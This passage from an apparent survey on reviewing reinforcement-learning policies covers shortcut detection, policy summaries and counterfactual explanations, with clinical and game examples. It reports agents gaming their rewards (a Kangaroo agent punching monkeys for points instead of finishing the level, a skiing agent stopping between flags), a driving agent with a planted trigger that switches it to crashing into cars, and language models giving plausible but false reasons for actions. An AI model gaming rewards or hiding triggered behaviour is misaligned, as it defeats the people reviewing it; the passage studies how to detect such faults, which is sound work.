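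To test the suspicion, the researchers used a version of the game in which the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. Both kinds of agent fell to the level of random play. The neural agent's failure was more striking because its importance maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the agent's choice, had highlighted both paddles and the ball, as expected of a competent player. The maps did not show how the agent used each object. The researchers got the idea for the test from the tree, but the tree could not prove anything about the neural agent because that agent was trained separately.

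Hiding the opponent creates an unfamiliar picture, which might confuse even an agent that watches the ball. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) reports that performance also dropped in a version of the game where the opponent stays in view but freezes while the ball travels towards the agent.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended this kind of test to 33 Atari games, with more than 220 variations. They argue that a fair test should make the game easier, since the added difficulty of a harder game may cause an agent to fail. Difficulty can't explain a failure when, for instance, all the cars on a road that the agent has to cross have stopped. About 130 people each practised one of 15 games and then played a variation of it. Their scores rose on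 13 of the games, while the most robust neural agent lost more than half its performance on ten.

The researchers picked these 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them, so the results can't be used to estimate how common shortcuts are, but they show that shortcuts are easy to find in agents with excellent scores. The tree-based agents held up better, losing less than 30% on nine of the 15 games, but they still did badly on most of the variations that changed how the game works.

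A readable policy can still contain shortcuts. Dillies and colleagues explain that describing a game in terms of objects does not separate two objects that always move together. Their own software, which tries to work out a game's rules from recordings of play, had this difficulty with Pong. It concluded that the opponent's paddle copies the ball's vertical speed. The paddle actually moves towards the ball, but the wrong rule was simpler and fitted nearly all the recorded frames. One remedy they propose is to let the software change the ball's speed and observe what happens to the paddle.

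### Removing an input or changing the reward

Delfosse and colleagues repaired the Pong agent by removing the opponent from its list of objects. Agents trained without this information could play both the ordinary game and the version with the invisible opponent. The repair did not hurt performance in the ordinary game, where the average score was 17.5. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents the same idea as a general method, in which the policy receives only the variables its designers consider causally relevant and so cannot exploit the others.

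Removing an input works well when the designers know that the policy doesn't need it. In Pong, the agent can win without seeing its opponent by hitting steep shots that are hard to return. Medical variables are rarely so easy to remove. Past fluid may correlate with severity, but it also affects what further fluid will do. Removing it could leave the policy unable to tell sicker patients from healthier ones, which is how treatment came to look harmful in the earlier two-group drug example. Another variable that correlates with severity, such as the past dose of vasopressors, might also replace it as a proxy. Anyone who removes an input from a clinical policy should therefore read the whole retrained policy again.

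Removing an input will not help if the reward is at fault. In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey from monkeys. But punching monkeys earns more points in total than climbing, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. The concept-based agent scored 2,777 points this way, close to the human score of 3,035, without completing the level. A rule to punch a nearby monkey looks reasonable on its own, since the monkeys are dangerous. To notice the fault, a reader has to see that no set of rules in the policy would take the kangaroo to the top.

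Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for moving towards the joey. The retrained agent completed the level every time, and its score rose to 4,050. Changing the reward can also introduce a new fault. In a skiing game where the player must pass between pairs of flags, they rewarded the agent for its position relative to the flags. It learned to stop between them, so they had to add another reward for speed.

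### Checking the direction of every rule

The question about direction is simple enough for a computer to check. An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, did this for a heating and cooling controller in a simulated five-zone building. They distilled the controller into a 599-leaf tree for Pittsburgh's climate and a 1,646-leaf tree for Tucson's. Each leaf sets a target temperature. An engineer cannot easily say what the target should be, because it depends on the weather and on how fast the room is warming or cooling. But the target must at least be above the current temperature if the room is too cold, and below it if the room is too warm.

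Their algorithm follows the path to each leaf to find which conditions lead there, then checks the target against this requirement. Every leaf in the Pittsburgh tree passed. In the Tucson tree, 88 leaves failed, about 5% of the total, all for rooms that were too cold. Tucson is warm, so its data may have included few cold rooms. An and colleagues corrected these leaves by setting the target to the middle of the comfortable range. This ensures that the temperature moves in the right direction, although they acknowledge that it may overshoot.

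An engineer would recognize any of these 88 faults at a glance but would be unlikely to read 1,646 leaves. Here the expert stated the requirement and the computer checked the leaves against it. The method only works for requirements that experts can state in advance and that hold without exception, which are harder to find in medicine. Even "a patient in shock needs a vasopressor" has exceptions, such as a patient who is bleeding and mainly needs blood.

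### Nineteen decisions in intensive care

A policy can also be made readable by restricting it to the few situations where there is a real choice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, took this approach to hypotension, or low blood pressure. They used 15,653 intensive-care stays, divided into one-hour steps, and four possible actions: no treatment, fluids, vasopressors, or both. They built the policy as follows:

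1. Select the hours in which mean arterial pressure, the average pressure over a heartbeat, was below 65. This gave 102,844 time points for training.
2. Learn a measure of similarity between patients, by giving more weight to the variables that best predict what clinicians did.
3. For each time point, look at the most similar cases. If at least 20 similar patients received one treatment and at least 20 received another, mark it as a decision point.
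4. Group the decision points into regions of similar patients, and split any region in which the patients who received different treatments differ too much.
5. Calculate the best action for each region from the recorded outcomes, and follow standard practice everywhere else.

The result was 19 regions, few enough to show in a single chart. Because the policy chooses only among treatments that many clinicians had given to similar patients, it largely avoids recommending rarely tried actions. Its off-policy estimates rested on the equivalent of 705 to 785 patients, compared with 1,000 for standard practice and a few hundred or fewer for other recent hypotension policies learned from the same database.

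Zhang and colleagues calculated three policies from the same data, each with a different reward. One reward was based on blood pressure, another on the observed death rate for each region and treatment, and the last only on whether the patient was alive after 30 days. They charted the three policies beside what clinicians had done. Most of the recommendations made clinical sense to them, but they singled out these regions for discussion:

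| Region | Patients | What clinicians did | What the policies advised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Borderline low pressure, other measurements not alarming | Tended to give vasopressors, with or without fluids | Blood-pressure reward: the same as clinicians. Other two rewards: no treatment |
| 6 | Already given much fluid and vasopressor, and needing a lot of oxygen | Vasopressors, with or without fluids | Both |
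| 7 | Already given high doses of vasopressor | Vasopressors, more often without fluids | Both |
| 17 and 18 | Lowest pressure, high lactate | Divided between treatments | Blood-pressure and death-rate rewards: no treatment |

Region 2 shows why comparing rewards is useful. The policy advises treatment there only when the reward is blood pressure itself, so the vasopressor may be improving the measurement more than the patient's condition. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the clinicians may also have been reacting mostly to the number. Reading the policy here gives as much reason to doubt standard practice as to doubt the policy.

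The three policies agreed in most regions, which the researchers take as a sign that the recommendations are robust. The agreement does suggest that the recommendations are robust to the choice of reward. But all three policies come from the same records, so if doctors treated the sicker patients in a region for reasons that nobody recorded, all three will probably contain the same error.

In regions 6 and 7, the policies seem to give less weight to earlier doses than clinicians do. Clinicians may hold back fluid in region 6 because it could enter the lungs of patients who already need extra oxygen. The policies might not account for this danger, or the clinicians might be too cautious. Zhang and colleagues leave the question open and recommend looking at similar cases.

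The advice for regions 17 and 18 resembles that of the sepsis policies Gottesman and colleagues examined. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these patients may be so ill that no treatment makes much difference. But the way they coded treatments could also have contributed to the advice. They count an unbroken stay in a region as one visit and label it with every treatment given during it. A patient who improves and leaves the region after an hour has had less time to receive treatment than one who stays for six hours. Quick recoveries are therefore more likely to count as "no treatment", which would make withholding treatment look better than it is. A reviewer could test this by comparing patients according to the treatment they received in their first hour in the region.

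The researchers also tried to find out why clinicians had acted differently from the policy. For 50 patients, they read the progress notes written around the time of the disagreement. The notes contained general plans such as "wean vasopressor as tolerated" but no reasons for particular actions. The clinicians who made the decisions might have been able to explain them, but researchers studying old records can only ask other clinicians to guess.

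### Error or discovery

A rule that surprises experts may be an error, or it may reflect something they did not know. They cannot always tell which just by reading the rule. A video streaming case includes one rule of each kind, and the engineers were able to test both.

*Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (2019) examines Pensieve, a learned policy that chooses one of six bitrates, from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second, for each four-second segment of an online video. Higher bitrates look better but can make the video stall. When the researchers distilled Pensieve into a decision tree, the top two layers tested the bitrate of the previous segment, which existing methods did not do. The researchers thought this might be a discovery, so they changed the network to give the previous bitrate a more direct effect on the output and retrained it. A standard score for viewing quality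 rose by 5.1% on average.

They also noticed that the policy hardly ever chose 1,200 or 2,850, which are both in the middle of the range. Avoiding the highest or lowest bitrate would be easier to understand, because some connections are never that fast or that slow. The researchers ran Pensieve on simulated connections of constant speed. At 3,000 kilobits per second, the best choice is always 2,850, and three conventional methods settled on it. Pensieve chose it 0.4% of the time and otherwise switched between 1,850 and 4,300. This is probably because it found four bitrates that worked fairly well early in training and stopped trying the other two.

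The researchers repaired the tree by adding more examples of the neglected bitrates to its training data, which raised viewing quality by about 1% on average over the original network. Other researchers had already reported the imbalance, and a count of actions revealed it rather than any one branch. The count is still worth copying because it is quick and shows which actions are missing.

The engineers could settle both questions because they could run the policy as often as they liked without harming anyone. For the patients in region 6, the equivalent would be a clinical trial. Until someone runs one, a reviewer can only sort surprising rules by how plausible and how dangerous they are. The reviewer could reasonably block a rule that contradicts established physiology, and record a rule that merely departs from usual practice as a question for research.

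### Starting from common practice

Another approach is to build a policy that contains few surprises from the start. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Litman and Johansson, 2025) fits a tree directly to clinicians' recorded decisions rather than distilling a neural policy. Each leaf groups patients whom clinicians treated in similar ways, and the new policy recommends the most common treatment in that leaf. A variant keeps the k most common treatments and rescales their probabilities. If clinicians in some leaf chose treatment A for 50% of patients, B for 30% and C for 20%, the policy with k = 1 always recommends A. With k = 2, it recommends A with probability 62.5% and B with probability 37.5%.

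Such a policy stays close to standard practice, so the records say more about how it would perform. In sepsis, with 25 possible treatments, the results on a test set of 2,297 patients were as follows:

| Policy | Estimated value (from −100 to +100) | Equivalent number of patients behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard practice | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment (k = 1) | 74.1 | 64 |
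| Three most common treatments (k = 3) | 75.1 | 629 |
| Four reinforcement-learning policies | 67.3 to 89.3 | 2 to 19 |
| Random treatment | 97.9 | 2 |

Random treatment had the best estimated result, but that estimate was based on about two patients, which shows how little the high estimates for the reinforcement-learning policies mean. The estimate for k = 1 is also not very reliable, since it varied considerably with how the researchers divided the data. The results were clearer for rheumatoid arthritis, a chronic joint disease. Always giving the most common treatment had an estimated benefit of 1.8 points on a disease-activity index, based on the equivalent of 406 patients.

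An expert reading this kind of tree has an easier task, because the recommended actions are familiar. The expert mainly has to check whether the tree includes everything that clinicians consider. If it does, differences in treatment within a leaf reflect differences between clinicians, and following the majority is a sensible default. If it does not, patients in the same leaf may have received different treatments because they needed them, and a single recommendation would then be wrong for some. The tree also cannot recommend anything that clinicians rarely do, even if it would work better, and it will repeat any mistake that most of them make.

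A tree of clinicians' decisions can also be readable without being accurate. *POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) models when doctors order brain scans for patients who may have Alzheimer's disease, using a tree that changes from visit to visit as the patient's history grows. In 8.4% of visits, the tree gave a scan a probability of at least 90%, but the doctor did not order one. Pace and colleagues suggest that some of these may be lapses by the doctor. But the tree predicted scans only moderately well, scoring 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the doctors may often have had reasons that the tree lacked. Five British clinicians rated how well they could understand the decision process in several models, giving this tree 8.3 out of 10 and a simpler tree that ignores the patient's history 9.3. The simpler tree's predictions scored only 0.53.

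## Choosing which behaviour to show the reviewer

When a policy is too large to read rule by rule, a reviewer can instead watch what it does. A simulated run can contain thousands of decisions, most of them routine, so a program has to select a few to show. This selection is called a policy summary, and is usually a handful of short clips or patient states.

### Scores based on Q-values

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced a selection rule that later studies often use for comparison. It scores each state by how much reward depends on the choice of action:

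importance(s) = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a)

The score is high when a car is approaching its motorway exit, because missing the exit means a long detour, and close to zero when the car is on an empty road. For a policy that always picks the action with the highest Q-value, this score equals the weight that VIPER gives a state when it fits a decision tree.

In the experiments, the program ran the policy 50 times, scored every state it reached and kept the five highest-scoring states. It cut a 40-step clip around each so that viewers could see what happened before and after the decision.

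In the basic method, a new state replaces the lowest-scoring state in the summary if it scores higher. The highest-scoring moments often resemble one another, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV adds variety by comparing the new state with the most similar one in the summary and replacing that one only if the new state scores higher.

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, look for states where acting at random would be much worse than taking the best action. They call a state critical if

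highest Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) over all actions > t

where t is a threshold that the researchers choose. They also give a rule for policies that assign a probability to each action. It uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability. Four equally likely actions have an entropy of 1.39. If one action has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. A state is critical if its entropy is below a threshold. This works best when training has encouraged the policy to act randomly wherever the choice makes little difference. Otherwise the policy may be nearly certain of its action everywhere, and every state will count as critical.

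### Ranking four patients by hand

The invented example below uses four patients, with risk from low to severe, and four possible treatments. The first four columns of numbers are a policy's Q-values, and the last three are importance scores. The last score is the gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions, and comes from a later version of HIGHLIGHTS.

| Patient | No treatment | Fluids | Vasopressor | Both | Best − worst | Best − average | Best − second best |
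|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stable, nearly ready to leave | 92 | 91 | 90 | 89 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| B: low pressure, fluid in the lungs | 40 | −50 | 42 | −20 | 92 | 39 | 2 |
| C: low pressure, dehydrated | −30 | 50 | −25 | −15 | 80 | 55 | 65 |
| D: severe shock | −38 | −40 | −41 | −39 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |

If the summary has room for two patients, all three scores select B and C. The reviewer sees the policy give a vasopressor to a patient whose lungs already contain fluid, and fluids to a patient who is dehydrated. Both choices look sensible. The summary leaves out A, for whom the treatment makes little difference, and D, who is in severe shock but gets no treatment under the policy.

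Suppose the correct values for D are −95 for no treatment, −50 for fluids, 0 for a vasopressor and 10 for both. The gap between best and worst would then be 105, which would put D at the top of the list. The error that makes the policy withhold treatment also keeps the patient out of the summary.

Adding variety does not solve this. If a fifth patient resembles B and scores 90, HIGHLIGHTS will drop C and show two nearly identical patients. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV will compare the fifth patient with B, which scores 92, and keep B and C. But it will still leave out D, whose score of 3 is lower than that of any patient already in the summary.

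The ranking also depends on the score. Scoring by the gap between the best and second-best action values ranks B almost last, because a vasopressor and no treatment have nearly equal values, although giving fluids would be a serious mistake. Scoring by the gap between the best and worst values can overstate importance when there are many actions. With the 25 treatment combinations used for sepsis, nearly every state may include one terrible option that the policy would never choose, which would make nearly all of them look important.

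### Faults that the scores miss

Amir and Amir acknowledge that a weak agent may fail to recognize the states that people consider important. This problem is worst in a safety review, which aims to find where the policy's values are wrong. A reward that omits some harm has the same effect as bad data, because two actions that differ only in that harm will have equal Q-values.

Some wrong values do put a state in the summary. If a few patients who survived by chance had raised the value of no treatment for D to 60, the state would score high, and the reviewer would see the policy withhold treatment. The scores don't reveal a fault when the policy wrongly gives all the actions similar values.

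Huang and colleagues hoped that people would notice when an important situation was missing from a policy's critical states. For example, a self-driving car's critical states might include red lights and pedestrians at crossings, but not pedestrians who cross elsewhere. A passenger who noticed the gap would know when to be ready to take over. The researchers tested this with 72 people and hand-made sets of critical states from Pong. One set left out the case where the paddle must move up at once to reach the ball.

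People trusted the policy significantly less when a critical state showed it making a wrong move, but not when one was missing. They took control somewhat more often after seeing sets with missing or unnecessary states, but this could easily have been chance (p = 0.11). With about 12 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect. Still, reviewers may not notice what a summary leaves out, so they could list the dangerous situations before seeing it and then check which ones it covers.

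### What viewers learn from the clips

Summaries of this kind help people tell a better policy from a worse one. Amir and Amir trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for different lengths of time and asked 40 people to compare them two at a time and choose the better one. The odds of choosing correctly were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. The opening clips were misleading because the best agent took more risks early on. In a second experiment, with 48 people, adding variety to the summaries made the odds of a correct choice between the two most similar agents 4.2 times as high.

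Huang and colleagues compared two driving policies with similar crash rates, one of which failed in some simple traffic situations. Sixty people saw critical states, random states or a one-minute drive. Only those who saw critical states took control from the worse policy significantly more often than from the better one. But they also took control less often overall, so the summaries made people trust both policies more.

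These studies asked people to compare policies or to decide when to intervene in a handful of situations. Faults are harder to notice when reviewing a single policy, because there may be no better policy to compare it with. Reviewers also cannot judge their accuracy by how confident they feel. Amir and Amir found that viewers' confidence did not consistently rise with accuracy, perhaps because viewers did not know what the summary had left out.

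### Where two policies disagree

If there is a second policy, the program can select states where the two choose different actions. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, noticed that summarising each policy separately can hide such differences. For example, an emergency stop may be the most important moment for two good driving policies, and both may handle it identically while following other cars at different distances.

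Their method runs one policy and asks at each step what the other would do. When the answers differ, it lets the second policy continue alone for a few steps, records where it ends up, and returns to the point of disagreement. It then repeats the process with the roles reversed, since each policy leads to different situations. To rank the disagreements, it compares the two end states:

importance = |V(end state under policy 1) − V(end state under policy 2)|

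Here V is the sum of both policies' estimates of a state's value, after putting them on the same scale. If one policy overtakes on the left and the other on the right, the car may end up in almost the same position either way, so the disagreement scores low. A disagreement that leaves one car on open road and the other boxed in scores high if both policies give the open road a higher value.

In one study, 74 people had to identify the stronger of two agents playing Frogger, a game about crossing a road and a river. Those who saw the agents' disagreements did significantly better than those who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips. The results were mixed when 45 people had to identify differences in driving style. The one clear advantage was partly luck, because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane.

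This kind of selection is useful after retraining. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, asked people to correct an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid, and then offered them an updated policy that might be better or worse. People tended to assume that their corrections had helped, but seeing both policies on the board where the two scores differed most countered this tendency and made their judgements more accurate. However, the program used the true score to choose that board, and a reviewer who doubts the reward function does not have the true score.

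Comparing two policies can reveal D even if the first policy gives all the treatments similar values, provided the second policy would treat the patient differently and values the outcome differently. However, two policies trained on the same records may share the error, in which case they won't disagree. The first policy can also be compared with standard practice, to show the reviewer where the program departs from what clinicians do.

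### Letting the reviewer search

A reviewer who suspects a fault needs to see particular situations, which may not be in the summary. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a search tool for finding them. The reviewer chooses how a clip should start and end, and can add a condition on what happens in between. For example, the car might start in lane 1 behind another car and finish in lane 4. The tool searches a library of recorded runs and plays the clips that match. It doesn't use the policy's Q-values, so the reviewer can find situations that are unimportant according to those values.

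The researchers tested ASQ-IT on a driving agent with a planted fault. The agent drove normally until it was in lane 2 with another car beside it in the lane below on the screen, then switched to a second policy that tried to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students with some training in AI had to find the event that triggered the switch. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five could watch up to 40 HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. After a practice task with a different agent, all the participants saw two videos of the fault, proposed triggers, and used their tool to test them.

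| | ASQ-IT | HIGHLIGHTS |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 8 | 5 |
| Proposed the exact trigger before using the tool on this agent | 2 | 4 |
| Gave the exact trigger as their final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Average score before (out of 3) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score after (out of 3) | 1.88 | 1.4 |

The HIGHLIGHTS group's initial guesses were better than the ASQ-IT group's, but its final answers were worse. Three of its members rejected the correct trigger for a broader one that was only partly correct. They complained that clips often showed the moments before a crash but not the event that had caused the change in driving. This happens because HIGHLIGHTS selects the states with the highest stakes, which come just before a collision, while the trigger may occur earlier, in a state that looks ordinary. ASQ-IT users could request clips containing the suspected trigger and check whether dangerous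 driving followed.

The groups were too small for a statistical comparison, and because they started at different levels, the change in scores is more informative than the final averages. The task was also easier than a real review in one respect, because the students already knew that the agent had a fault and what the fault looked like. A reviewer usually has to discover both.

ASQ-IT can also miss relevant behaviour. Experts decide in advance which features users can search for, and the driving version did not include speed. If the trigger had been a certain speed, users could not have searched for it directly. The tool also returns only situations that the agent encountered in the recorded runs. Amitai and colleagues suggest starting with HIGHLIGHTS for an overall impression and then investigating with searches.

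### Summaries written by language models

Viewers of clips have to work out the general pattern themselves. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a language model to do this instead. It runs the policy for 50 episodes, turns each observation and action into a sentence, and prompts the model to describe the policy's habits, strengths and weaknesses. To reduce the influence of any one answer, it generates ten summaries, measures how similar they are in meaning, and picks one at a middling distance from their average.

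Six experts, all graduate students who work on reinforcement learning, watched two-minute videos of agents in simple grid games and wrote their own summaries. The generated summaries covered 81% of the experts' points on average, with half credit for partial matches. The experts then judged the generated points that they had not made themselves, and the generated summaries scored 82% for accuracy, again with half credit for partly correct points. Both partly correct and false points lowered the score. For example, all three experts who assessed one agent rejected the statement that it often checks for walls in its path and on neighbouring squares.

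In a larger study, 192 people compared the text with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips of agents that had to fetch a key and unlock a door. They found the text better for understanding overall behaviour in 75.5% of cases. They then matched a summary, either text or clips, to one of three videos. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats for any of the three agents: one that went efficiently to its goal, one that could see only nearby squares, and one that acted at random. For the short-sighted agent, people who read the text were significantly more confident.

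One participant liked the text because it explained why an agent took strange turns. But the language model had only a record of the agent's observations, actions and rewards, so it could describe a pattern, but any reason it gave was a guess. A summary of general habits may also omit a fault because it occurs only once in 50 episodes, or because the sentences describing the game leave out the relevant detail.

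### False explanations that sound reasonable

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) try to keep a language model's explanations closer to the policy's behaviour. They distil the policy into a decision tree, extract the path that leads to a particular action, and give this path to the language model with a description of the task. The language model then explains the action in ordinary language.

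The experiment used simulated robots that search a building, clear rubble and rescue victims. Some robots explored every room before clearing any rubble. A domain expert judged 20 explanations from each method, all for situations where the robot's next move fitted either exploring or clearing rubble. When given the tree path, GPT-4 identified the exploring strategy in 90% of cases but the immediate goal in only 35%. When given examples of the robot's behaviour instead, or the current situation alone, it never identified the strategy. Its explanations described the robot as trying to clear rubble and rescue people.

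The model made the same assumption about other robots, which followed a fixed route and ignored victims and rubble. With the tree path, it recognized this behaviour in 80% of cases, while the other methods almost always failed. The assumption is dangerous in a review because the model may describe what a sensible robot would do, and so give a good reason for a bad action.

Readers are poor at catching hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as facts. Zhang and colleagues asked 29 people to predict a robot's next move and mark anything false or illogical in the explanations. Their marks had no significant relation to which statements were actually false. Participants predicted moves much better with explanations based on tree paths than with those based on examples of behaviour, but did not significantly prefer the tree-path explanations. Some liked an explanation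 they knew did not fit the robot's strategy, because it could have been true of another robot.

Hallucinations did not measurably reduce people's accuracy in predicting the next move. But a reviewer also has to judge whether the reason for a move is acceptable, and a false reason can affect that judgement even when the predicted move is correct. Newer language models may hallucinate less often than GPT-4, but reviewers still need a way to check their explanations. One option is to search for counterexamples to each general claim. For example, to check a claim that the robot always clears rubble when it finds some, the reviewer can look for clips in which it finds rubble and moves on without clearing it.

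### Summaries for operators and teams

An operator who can stop an agent has to predict where it will go wrong. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *“Trust me on this” Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, score a summary by how much a learner could infer from it. They train a simple prediction model on the clips in the summary, then test it on other recorded states:

score = average of log P(the agent's action | state)

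P is the probability that the prediction model gives to the action the agent took. If the agent behaves unusually in the left lane, a summary without left-lane driving will score badly because the model will not predict that behaviour. Two other proposed scores measure how well a summary allows a learner to estimate Q-values, but they were not tested on the stopping task.

In one study, a car drove well in three lanes but followed a crude policy in the leftmost lane, only accelerating or only braking. The 160 participants watched a summary of five episodes, then chose from each pair of paused scenes the one in which they would take over. Those shown a higher-scoring summary made better choices (p = 0.02).

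Because this score measures predictability, it can favour states that are unimportant according to the policy's own values. It would still give little weight to a fault in one state out of 10,000, which hardly changes the average. People also pay more attention to some events than others. When a summary included a collision, viewers in a pilot study matched it with other collision scenes, regardless of speed or lane changes.

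When several agents work together, their coordination may be at fault even if each agent behaves sensibly. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, summarize each run as a diagram showing the tasks, which agents did them, and which tasks had to come first. Suppose one robot clears a corridor, another fetches a stretcher, and both then carry a victim out. The diagram has arrows from the first two tasks to the third, but none between the first two, because their order is unknown.

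Twenty people answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with these diagrams and 3.1 with a separate flowchart for each agent. Another 21 people used written answers to questions about when agents do a task, why they do not do it, and what they do next. They performed better on all three kinds of question when the answers included possible conditions as well as certain ones.

Each diagram covers only one run. In the largest search-and-rescue test, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams, so choosing the most frequent one would not give the reviewer a representative run. A reviewer would also need to search all the runs for dangerous patterns, such as two robots entering a room that a third has not yet cleared.

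### A mixed selection

No single rule covers everything a reviewer needs. With time for 40 states, a reasonable starting point is ten of each of these kinds:

- Important states, chosen with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV or a similar rule, let the reviewer check the policy's actions where its own values indicate that much depends on them. In the example, these are B and C.
- Random states show ordinary behaviour. They also allow an estimate of how common a fault is, which the other groups do not, because their selection favours particular kinds of state.
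- Rare states test situations and actions with few records, where the policy's estimates are least reliable. A small random sample will usually miss them.
- Reviewer-chosen states cover dangers that the policy may not recognize. A clinician who asks for patients in severe shock will find D, whatever its Q-values.

For an updated policy, some of the 40 should be states where its action differs from the old policy's. Reviewers should list their own choices before seeing the others, so that the program's selection does not influence what they ask for. The display should also state how often each kind of situation occurs. Amir and Amir recommend this so that viewers do not give one striking event too much weight, and the pilot study with collisions suggests that this can happen.

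## Changing the situation to see whether the action changes

A clip shows what a policy does in one situation, but not which features of the situation led to the action. A reviewer can find out by altering the situation and running the policy again, as researchers did when they hid the opponent in Pong. One way to choose the alteration is a counterfactual search, in which a program looks for the smallest change that would make the policy act differently. This can reveal a dependence that nobody suspected. The other is a sweep, in which the reviewer moves one variable through its range and checks whether the action changes in the direction experts expect.

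### The smallest change that alters the action

Suppose a policy π chooses action a in situation s, and a reviewer asks why it did not choose a different action a′. The counterfactual explanation is the situation s′ that solves this problem:

minimize distance(s, s′)
subject to: π(s′) = a′, s′ is realistic, and s′ is reachable from s

The program considers every situation in which the policy would choose a′, discards those that could not occur or could not follow from the present situation, and returns the remaining one most like the present situation.

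In an invented example, a patient has a mean arterial pressure of 60 and has had no vasopressor, and the policy advises none. It would advise the drug if the pressure were 45, or if the pressure were still 60 but the patient were already receiving a small dose. If the change in pressure is one standard deviation and the change in dose is 0.2 standard deviations, the search returns the change in dose because it is smaller. The reviewer learns that the policy readily continues a treatment doctors have begun, but would let the pressure fall much further before starting it.

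The answer depends on how the program measures distance, and the nearest alternative is not always the most informative, so a reviewer would do better to look at several alternatives. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), which concerns ordinary prediction models, 20 crowd workers preferred the nearest explanation in only 63.81% of cases.

A search that does not require realistic results can return an image with changes too small for a person to notice, because such changes are sometimes enough to alter a network's output. On patient records, it can return a combination of measurements that no living person has.

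Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, build in reachability by searching for a sequence of actions that leads from s to s′. Their program prefers the sequence with the lowest score:

score = α × (number of actions, scaled to between 0 and 1) + β × (1 − probability that the policy takes those actions) + γ × (1 − probability that it then chooses a′)

The weights α, β and γ set the importance of each part. If the policy would take the two actions in a sequence with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the middle part is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.28. The last part matters because chance events can change the situation before the sequence is complete.

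Reachability is useful to someone who wants advice, such as a loan applicant deciding what to do next, but it is less useful for finding faults. Pong with an invisible opponent never arises in ordinary play, yet it exposed the agents' shortcut. Favouring the policy's usual actions also steers the search away from rare situations, where its estimates are least reliable. In a simple grid game, RACCER found no counterfactual for about a quarter of the requests. In about two-thirds of those failures, a well-trained agent would never have chosen the requested action.

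### An agent that could not see its own ship

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) tested whether counterfactual explanations help people find a planted fault. They used Space Invaders, a game in which the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen, shoots at approaching aliens and shelters behind barriers. One agent learned from the normal screen, and the other from a screen with the ship's area masked, so it could not see where its own ship was. The two agents' average scores were almost equal.

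The researchers had first tried cruder faults, which viewers would have noticed without any explanation. An agent that could see only half of the screen stayed in that half, and one that could not see bullets spent most of its time under the barriers.

To generate a counterfactual image, the method works as follows:

1. A network compresses the game image and discards whatever would reveal the agent's next action.
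2. A second network learns to redraw the image from this compressed version and the agent's action probabilities.
3. The program takes z, a list of numbers that summarizes the agent's internal response to the image, and adjusts it a little at a time until action a′ becomes likely.
4. The second network redraws the image using the new action probabilities.

The third step looks for the list z′ that minimizes

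‖z′ − z‖² + log(1 − P(a′ | z′))

The first term keeps z′ close to z, and the second falls as a′ becomes more probable.

For comparison, Olson and colleagues used real frames from 25 million they had recorded during play. For each situation, they looked at the frames where the agent had acted differently and found the one closest to that situation in the agent's internal representation.

The 60 participants, none of them experts in machine learning, played the game for five minutes and watched a video of each agent. They then said which agent was malfunctioning and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. Next they went through ten explanations for each agent. Each explanation showed the original frame, the changed frame and a version with the differences highlighted, and participants ticked the objects that the agent seemed to pay attention to. Finally, they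 saw a tally of their ticks and answered the same questions again.

| | Generated images | Nearest real frames |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 30 | 30 |
| Identified the faulty agent from the videos | 17 (57%) | 19 (63%) |
| Identified it after the explanations | 27 (90%) | 14 (47%) |
| Could not tell, before and after | 3, then 1 | 2, then 7 |
| Named the exact fault, before and after | none, then 60% | none, then 17% |

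The fall from 63% to 47% was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), so the real frames may not have made the results worse, but they clearly helped little. Guessing both the agent and the object would identify the exact fault 12.5% of the time.

The difference probably comes from what else changed in the pictures. In the generated images for the faulty agent, the ship never moved, while other objects changed. A viewer can notice that pattern across ten images only if irrelevant things mostly stay the same. The nearest real frame was often very different from the original, even though it was chosen from 25 million. Some of these frames had many more or fewer aliens, and some came from the start of a new game. In one, the ship had moved, which suggested that its position mattered to an agent that could not see it.

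The generated images were visibly imperfect. Another 30 people rated their realism at 4.0 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.97 for real frames. For this task, a slightly blurred image with one relevant change was still more useful than a perfect image with many irrelevant changes.

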